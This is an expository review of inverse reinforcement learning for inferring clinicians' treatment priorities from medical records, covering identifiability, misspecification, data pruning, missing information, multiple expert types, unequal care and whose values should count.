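Observing an expert in several settings, where the reward stays the same but the consequences of actions differ, can reveal more about the reward than observing a single setting. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let a program choose the settings in which it observes an expert. If the program can choose any consequences for each action, it can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. If it must choose from a fixed list of settings, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

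The vasopressor example shows why so few experiments are enough. If each patient's break-even weight were in the middle of the remaining range, each decision by a doctor who made no mistakes would halve that range, and five more decisions would narrow it from 0.42 to 0.013. Researchers can't choose how real patients respond to a drug, but they could describe hypothetical patients with the chances of benefit and harm they need.

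Records from several hospitals might also provide the variety. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that experts who share a reward but act in different environments, or discount the future differently, can in some cases reveal it up to a constant. It also shows that no number of experts is enough when the problem has exogenous variables, which change regardless of what the expert does. A patient's age is such a variable, and a reward for being young would not affect any doctor's decisions, so the decisions could not reveal it. The paper also describes situations in which a reward that isn't fully known can still be used to train a good policy for a new environment.

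The requirement that all the experts share one reward is harder to meet. The Plymouth GPs worked in the same area and still disagreed about whether smoking was a reason to treat. If two hospitals treat similar patients differently, their patients may respond differently to treatment or their doctors may want different things. A method that assumes a shared reward will attribute the whole difference to how patients respond.

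### Keeping all the weights that fit

Researchers can also keep the whole range of weights and look at what follows from each. Lizotte and colleagues compute the best treatment for every possible weighting at once. With two components, each treatment's value at the last decision is a straight line as the weight on the second component goes from 0 to 1. They illustrate this with four treatments:

| Treatment | Value if only the first component counts | Value if only the second counts | Best when the second component's weight is |
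|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never |

The best achievable value follows the highest line at each weight, so it consists of straight pieces that meet at 0.43 and 0.75. For an earlier decision, the program averages these values over the states that might come next. The average also consists of straight pieces, usually more of them. Within each piece, every treatment's value is a straight line, so the program can find the best treatment as before. It repeats these steps for each earlier decision, back to the first.

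Lizotte and colleagues designed their method for trials that assign treatments at random. It doesn't infer anyone's weights, but they suggest IRL as a possible way to find a decision maker's preferences. The two would work well together. If decisions place w between 0.25 and 0.67, a patient with robust kidneys (break-even 0.06) should get the higher dose under every weight in that range, so a more precise estimate is unnecessary. For a patient whose kidneys are already failing (break-even 0.60), the choice depends on whether w is above or below 0.60, and the program should prompt for this information.

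Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, also plan for a range of weights. They expect weights to change, for example when a model from a hospital that prioritizes a cancer drug's efficacy is used in palliative care, where side effects matter more. They think experts can often give a reasonable range of weights but not say how likely each one is. Their program learns a simple model of how patients respond, which it fits so that the resulting treatment is good on average across the range and still does well under the original weights. On simulated problems and real data about low blood pressure, it did better under new weights than models trained only to predict accurately or only for the original weights. However, counting every weight in the range equally is still a choice, and it depends on the components' units.

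*Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020), the published version of the study of admissible rewards, uses the records to limit the set in four steps.

1. The designer proposes weights.
2. The program learns the best policy for them and estimates its totals from the records, counting recorded care more heavily the more it resembles the policy.
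3. The program checks two ratios. In the ventilation study, the doctors' own care had to score between 56% and 180% of the new policy's estimated score, and the lower confidence limit on that score had to be at least 60% of the estimate.
4. If the weights fail, the failed test gives a flat boundary with those weights on the wrong side. The program looks for the nearest weights that satisfy all the boundaries so far, and repeats the process. Its answer is the average over all the rounds.

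These limits are also choices. In a simulated test with true weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a loose limit on the first ratio admitted about half of the candidates, while a strict one admitted only the true weights. The ratios also require positive scores, so Prasad and colleagues added a constant to the reward in that test. A larger constant would bring the first ratio closer to 1 and let more weights pass, even if it changed no decisions.

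For ventilation, they started from four sets of weights on the penalties for long ventilation, reintubation and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator.

| Starting weight | Final weight on long ventilation | Final weight on reintubation | Final weight on vital signs | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on long ventilation | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | from 8 to 14 |
| All on reintubation | −0.07 | 0.77 | 0.16 | from 304 to 352 |
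| All on vital signs | 0.15 | −0.21 | 0.66 | from 32 to 37 |
| Split equally | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | from 16 to 33 |

All four changes brought the policy closer to the recorded care, which made it easier to evaluate, but the final weights differ greatly. The records seem consistent with a reward mostly about long ventilation, one mostly about reintubation and one mostly about vital signs. In the earlier version of the study, the first set also ended at different weights (0.82, 0.13 and 0.05).

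Two of the final sets contain a negative weight on a penalty, which turns it into a bonus. One set gives a small reward for long ventilation. Prasad and colleagues found that many admissible weights did this, which again fits cautious weaning. The other set rewards reintubation, which no doctor wants. A designer could exclude that set by fixing the signs of the weights in advance, which requires knowing only that reintubation is bad for patients, not how bad.

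## When clinicians do not decide as the methods assume

Even a perfect expert's decisions usually fit many sets of weights. Clinicians also make mistakes, follow habits and hospital rules, act on information that nobody records, and disagree with each other. Any method that infers weights from behaviour has to assume some link between what clinicians want and what they do. When the real link is different, the method is misspecified, and more data can increase statistical confidence in the wrong weights.

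### Telling goals from mistakes

A program might try to learn this link along with the goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why behaviour alone is not enough for that. It describes a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into decisions, including any biases and errors. An observer sees only the decisions, and if any planner is allowed, every reward fits every policy.

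Suppose a doctor always gives the higher vasopressor dose to patients like the first one in the earlier table, and always gives the lower dose to those whose kidneys are failing. All of these accounts fit:

| Account | What the doctor wants | How the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Adequate pressure and healthy kidneys | Picks the best dose |
| Habit | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |
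| Ritual | To give exactly these doses | Picks the best dose |
| Perverse | Low pressure and kidney injury | Picks the worst dose by that standard |

Watching the doctor in other hospitals wouldn't necessarily help, because each account can be extended to cover whatever the doctor does there.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Habit and ritual are among the simplest accounts by this measure, because each needs little more than a list of what the doctor does. A realistic account has to describe the doctor's goals and biases separately, so they expect it to be longer. The perverse account is about as long as the sensible one, since it only reverses two signs. Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument holds for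 what they call reasonable languages, but not for every possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must bring in assumptions about people that can't be learned from their behaviour. In medicine, some of these are easy to defend. Nobody thinks intensive-care doctors want to injure kidneys, and fixing the sign of each weight rules out an account in which they do. Assuming that doctors do better than chance can also rule it out, although the estimates from STEP-BD violated that assumption. It is much harder to say how far a doctor's reluctance to end ventilation comes from caution and how far from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other to be irrational and often agree about it. Researchers could therefore ask clinicians which past decisions they consider mistakes, instead of having a program infer them.

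### How much error the standard models tolerate

Researchers normally assume a model of behaviour and hope that it is close enough to how people actually decide. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a reward inferred from unlimited data with a wrong model would still identify the best treatments, and when it would still rank all policies correctly.

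| Assumption about the doctor | Still finds the best treatments if | Still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses a best action | The doctor uses every best action and no others | Never guaranteed |
| Noisy-choice model | The best actions are always the most common ones | Only α is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the noise level is wrong |

The noisy-choice model can often identify the best treatment even when clinicians don't choose as it assumes. Suppose that a doctor's real w is 0.50 and that, contrary to the model's assumption, the doctor picks the better dose 70% of the time regardless of the size of the difference. Fitting the model to equal numbers of the three imaginary vasopressor patients gives a w of about 0.43. The recommendations for all three stay correct, but a patient with a break-even weight of 0.45 would get the wrong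 dose. The guarantee doesn't cover this patient because it applies to a reward flexible enough to fit every decision, and a weighted sum of two components isn't that flexible.

Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones. If doctors keep most patients on the ventilator longer than their own goals justify, the wrong treatment is also the most common one, and the model will infer that doctors prefer it.

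None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a doctor gives a treatment that causes the patient one unit of discomfort now for a benefit 24 hours later. The benefit must be worth at least 1.3 units to the doctor if γ is 0.99, and at least 12.5 if γ is 0.90. Researchers usually pick γ for convenience, and the doctor may not discount at a constant rate. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, so that each extra hour of delay matters less the further away the benefit already is.

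A wrong model of what the treatment does is just as damaging, and the doctor can be the one who has it. Suppose a doctor with a w of 0.35 believes that the higher dose adds 0.20 to the chance of kidney injury, when it really adds 0.10. The doctor's break-even weight is then 0.40, so the doctor gives the lower dose. A researcher who knows the true risk will wrongly conclude that w is below 0.25. Such errors are probably common, since the GPs' risk judgements in Harries's experiment barely followed a standard calculator.

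These theorems are all or nothing, so they count a tiny error in γ as a failure even if it hardly changes the recommendations. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), reports that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, but it does not establish how often this happens. Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, cited in the longer treatment, also found large errors from wrong models, but the errors shrank as the models became more realistic.

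### Removing decisions that colleagues would not have made

Another response is to clean the data. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, fit a reward to all the records, discard the patients whose treatment departs furthest from it, and fit again. They used MIMIC-IV data on 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted the patients' measurements into 200 typical states. Each patient's trajectory of n decisions gets the score

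$$C = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} e^{\,r_{\text{chosen}}(t)-r_{\text{best}}(t)}\right)^{1/n}$$

where the two r's are the rewards expected at the next step from the doctor's choice and from the best choice. If half of the decisions fall short by 0.2 and the rest are the best available, the average shortfall is 0.1 and the score is e^(−0.1), or 0.90. In the main analysis, Bovenzi and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the trajectories. They reason that a patient who received a few visibly poor decisions probably received others that the first fit missed.

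Bovenzi and colleagues describe the resulting change in the learned policies as small but meaningful. It is hard to tell whether the change was an improvement. Patients whose trajectories were discarded were not significantly more or less likely to have died in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). They note that death is a crude measure, and differences in how ill the patients were could also hide an effect. Discarded trajectories did tend to end in states with lower rewards, but those rewards come from the same method that chose what to discard.

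Some of the rewards are also implausible as doctors' goals. In the 25 best-rewarded sepsis states after the second fit, patients were breathing 100% oxygen on average, which doctors give when lower concentrations are not enough. The strictest setting for low blood pressure apparently kept only a fifth of the trajectories, and with it the average heart rate in the best-rewarded states rose from 77 to 103 beats a minute.

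Agreement with colleagues is a fair test of quality only when mistakes are scattered and colleagues are mostly right. If a unit usually sedates patients too heavily, the method will discard the trajectories of doctors who don't. It will also discard those of doctors who acted on something missing from the records, such as the sound of fluid on the lungs, if most patients with the same recorded measurements didn't have it. Doctors in a minority because of their values, like the three Plymouth GPs who were more willing to prescribe to smokers, would be indistinguishable from doctors who make errors. The method also discards a fixed share of trajectories even if all the care was good.

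Cleaning the data by removing exceptions to the most common treatment can reduce noise in a small dataset, but it reinforces a mistake that most doctors share instead of correcting it. When the most common treatment is also the best one, a sufficiently flexible noisy-choice model finds it without cleaning, given enough data.

Singh and colleagues, who propose learning from clinicians' overrides, object to treating a departure from the consensus as the clinician's error.

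Researchers can judge care by its results instead. Yang, Gao and Chi (2023), in *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions*, trained 100 programs to predict septic shock from what doctors knew before the first treatment. They kept patients who never developed shock even though more than 80 of the programs had predicted it, reasoning that the treatment had probably worked. This gives credit for doing better than expected, which is fairer than comparing raw death rates. But only 195 of the 23,901 patients who avoided shock qualified. If the programs had wrongly predicted shock in 0.8% of the patients who would have avoided it anyway, those errors alone would have produced 195 apparent successes.

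### When good decisions look like mistakes

Apparent mistakes may be good decisions based on information that the records lack, as in the earlier example of fluid on the lungs. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, May 2026) gives another example. Suppose treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, treatment B is best for everyone else, and doctors always choose correctly. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL would conclude that B is better and that the doctors got a quarter of the cases wrong.

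The records fit both explanations equally well, so the choice between them depends on whether the researcher trusts the records or the doctors. Benac and colleagues openly assume that the doctors can be trusted. Armstrong and Mindermann say observers can't avoid making an assumption of this kind. Benac and colleagues then ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to be nearly optimal.

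Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, has two stages. The first fits one reward, r̄, to all the recorded data with maximum causal entropy IRL. The second keeps that reward fixed and lets each patient n have a small private adjustment:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

Here x is the patient's recorded state and a is the treatment. The μ's are K reference points among the recorded states, and κ is close to 1 when the patient is near a reference point and close to 0 when far from it. A positive z increases the appeal of treatment a for this patient near that reference point. The program searches for adjustments that explain the decisions while keeping the z's small. The average total size of a patient's z's measures how much may be missing.

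In the blood-pressure example, patients who received A would need an adjustment in favour of A, and those who received B would need much less adjustment, because the shared reward already favours B.

Benac and colleagues tested the measure by hiding information. One test used a simulator of a slow-growing brain tumour, with 500 simulated patients and 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The other used MIMIC-IV patients with low blood pressure, whose doctors chose each hour whether to give a vasopressor, intravenous fluid, both, or neither. In the table, quiescent tissue is the part of the tumour that isn't growing.

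| Data | What the program could see | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour simulator | All but quiescent tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Tumour simulator | Quiescent tissue, damaged quiescent tissue and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 14 measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
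| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The measure rises as the researchers hide more useful information and hardly changes when they add measurements that predict little, as it should. It also shows where the records lack useful information. When the program was given only the time, ordinary IRL did poorly around months 3, 9 and 22 of the tumour simulation, and the large adjustments fell near those months. In a hospital, researchers could use this to decide which moments to ask doctors about.

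The 89% to 91% match rates in intensive care are less impressive. Benac and colleagues compare them with 50% to 60% for earlier methods, but their program fits 120 numbers per patient (30 reference points for each of four treatments) to the same decisions it is then tested on. The change in the size of the adjustment is more informative. Adding all the measurements that the study took from MIMIC-IV made the adjustment 59% smaller than with time alone, so a good deal remains unexplained.

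We can't tell how much of the remainder is due to missing information, because each patient's adjustment would look the same if the doctor had made a mistake, followed a personal habit or wanted something different for that patient. The method also doesn't correct the weights. The first stage estimates the shared reward without accounting for the missing information, and the second stage leaves that reward unchanged. A large adjustment is therefore a reason not to interpret the shared reward as the doctors' goals.

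### Several doctors and changing goals

Fitting one set of weights to doctors who disagree can describe none of them well. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume instead that there are several types of expert, each with its own weights, who all obey the same absolute limits. The probability of a permitted trajectory ζ is

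$$P(\zeta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\frac{e^{\,w_k\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z_k}$$

where π_k is the share of trajectories that come from type k. The rest is the maximum-entropy formula, applied with that type's weights. Forbidden trajectories have a probability of zero.

The trajectories have no type labels, so the program alternates between two steps. It first uses the current weights to estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type. It then refits each type's weights, counting a trajectory more heavily the more likely it is to belong to that type. In the same step, it adds a limit forbidding a state that no expert visited if that limit makes the data noticeably more probable.

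For example, suppose that half of all doctors have a w of 0.2 and the other half a w of 0.8, and that α is 10 for both groups. For the first vasopressor patient, doctors in the first group choose the higher dose 45% of the time, and those in the second group choose it 90% of the time. If a doctor gives one such patient the higher dose, the probability that the doctor belongs to the second group is therefore two-thirds. If the same doctor gives the higher dose to nine of ten such patients, the probability rises to 99%.

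Sorting doctors in this way requires many decisions from each doctor, and MIMIC doesn't reliably identify who made each decision. Researchers can sort patients' stays instead, but several doctors may treat one patient, and the resulting groups may reflect differences between patients more than differences between doctors.

Shah and colleagues have tested the method only on small grids, where one type of simulated expert liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, the method recovered each type's main preference. Its error in identifying the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But a version restricted to a single type had an error of 0.0267, against 0.0233 for two types in the same test. Most of the advantage over the earlier methods therefore doesn't seem to come from allowing for several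 types of expert.

The program also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither expert had entered them. In medicine, the same error could prohibit a treatment that doctors had never needed or one too new to appear in the records. The user also has to choose the number of types in advance. Too few would blend different priorities, and too many would split one priority into several.

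One doctor's goals may also change as an illness develops. Yang and colleagues tested the method described earlier, which fits separate policies to different periods of a patient's stay, on antibiotic decisions in sepsis. They used the 195 patients selected by outcome to compare it with sorting whole patients into groups. In the table, AUC is the probability that the program ranks a moment when the doctor gave antibiotics above one when the doctor didn't.

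| Method | AUC | Decisions matched |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 0.817 | 74.0% |
| Groups of whole patients | 0.807 | 74.8% |
| A separate policy for each kind of stage | 0.869 | 83.6% |
| Stages, then grouped by how doctors decided | 0.904 | 86.5% |
| The same, with stages refined by an inferred reward | 0.905 | 86.7% |

Dividing patients' stays into stages helped a great deal, but grouping whole patients did not. This is good evidence that clinicians decide about antibiotics differently at different stages. It is weaker evidence that their goals change, since a fixed reward with a condition, such as protecting the kidneys only once blood pressure is stable, could lead to the same decisions. The only step that used IRL to infer a reward, in the last row, added 0.001 to the AUC, although it raised the share of antibiotic decisions the program identified from 78% to 83%.

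### Shortages, protocols and unequal care

Doctors also decide under pressures that have little to do with the patient. The doctor in the earlier ventilator example would accept one extra percentage point of risk for six fewer hours on the machine. If another patient is waiting for the bed, the same doctor might accept that risk for only three fewer hours. Records from a crowded winter would then give each hour twice as much weight, and a program trained on them would keep hurrying patients off ventilators in a quiet summer. A partial remedy is to record how full the unit was and make the demand for beds a separate component of the reward, which a designer can leave out.

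Protocols hide doctors' priorities in a different way. If a hospital requires a vasopressor whenever mean pressure falls below 65 mmHg, the resulting decisions reveal what whoever wrote the protocol wanted, while the doctors who follow it might have chosen 60 or 70. Bovenzi and colleagues observe that sepsis has fairly clear treatment guidelines, while many intensive-care units have no specific protocol for low blood pressure. Doctors' own judgement, including any bias, can therefore affect the treatment of low blood pressure more than that of sepsis.

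Bovenzi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Among patients with low blood pressure, the expected reward lost by departing from the consensus differed by race (p = 0.036), insurance (p = 0.007) and marital status (p < 0.001). They found no such differences in sepsis, although they attribute the racial difference to sepsis in the paper's introduction. They conclude that Black patients would benefit more than White patients from consensus treatment, which suggests that Black patients were receiving worse care.

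The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The inferred reward, which can range from −1 to 1, differed by 0.0098 between Black and White patients, and it doesn't measure anyone's health. White patients also made up 86% of the group, so the consensus largely reflects how doctors treat White patients. A departure from it might be neglect or a suitable response to a difference that the 200 states don't capture.

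A more direct test is to learn a policy from one group of patients and apply it to another. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose this for sepsis in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*. A policy learned from men's records, for example, would predict what a woman would have received if doctors had treated her as they treat men with the same measurements. They assembled 9,306 patients from MIMIC-IV and 54,594 from a Boston-area hospital network, but left the comparison to future work. So far they report that a program can imitate the doctors' doses reasonably well, and that in plots of the raw data women tended to receive less vasopressor than men but mostly similar amounts of fluid.

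Those plots don't adjust for how ill the patients were, so they don't establish unequal treatment. Jeong and colleagues also cite Fowler and colleagues (2007), who found that severely ill women were less likely than men to receive life support such as mechanical ventilation. This finding is more worrying because severity of illness is the most obvious innocent explanation for a difference in treatment.

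If care is unequal, the inferred weights can reproduce the inequality. Suppose doctors treat men as though w were 0.50 and women as though it were 0.20. With an α of 10, patients like the first vasopressor patient get the higher dose 73% of the time if they are men and 45% of the time if they are women. A program that learns separate weights for men and women will always give such men the higher dose and such women the lower one.

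Learning one weight for everybody avoids this, but not all of the harm. With equal numbers of men and women, the pooled weight is about 0.34. Both sexes get the higher dose in this case, which is fairer than what the doctors did. But patients with a break-even weight of 0.45 will all get the lower dose, although a w of 0.50 favours the higher one. The lower standard that doctors applied to women has reduced the treatment of men as well, so equal treatment under the inferred weights doesn't show that the weights are good. The records can't establish which of the doctors' decisions should count, so someone has to decide that.

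### Whose values should count

Even if all of these problems were solved and a program learned a doctor's priorities exactly, that would not settle whether those priorities should decide a particular patient's treatment.

There are good reasons to start with clinicians. They have seen how treatments turn out for many patients, while most patients face the choice for the first time. Patients in septic shock often can't answer questions. Clinicians' decisions may already reflect what patients want, as Luckett and colleagues assume when they treat the inferred weight as the patient's own.

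That assumption is doubtful as a general rule. Many of the Plymouth GPs showed no significant response to the patient's wishes, and a program that learned from them would ignore those wishes too. Patients also differ in what they want. Shah and colleagues give the example of cancer treatment, where some patients will accept severe side effects to live longer and others prefer less intensive treatment and a better quality of life.

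They suggest extending their method to this situation by learning the limits that all patients share, such as the highest safe level of toxicity, separately from each patient's preferences. This is sensible because clinicians know more about which treatments are dangerous, while patients know more about what they are willing to go through. But if the program infers patients' preferences from the treatments they received, it may be inferring their doctors' preferences again. For example, it will treat a patient whose doctor never offered the gentler treatment as someone who chose the aggressive one.

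Questionnaires avoid this problem for patients who can answer them. For those who can't, weights inferred from clinicians could be a starting point that relatives or an advance directive can change. This works only if people can see the weights and understand them as trade-offs, which rules out a reward hidden in a neural network.

The disagreement can change treatment even when the method infers the doctor's weight perfectly. Suppose the doctor's w is 0.50, but the patient dreads dialysis and has a w of 0.15. In the original vasopressor example, the higher dose scores better under the doctor's weight and the lower dose scores better under the patient's.
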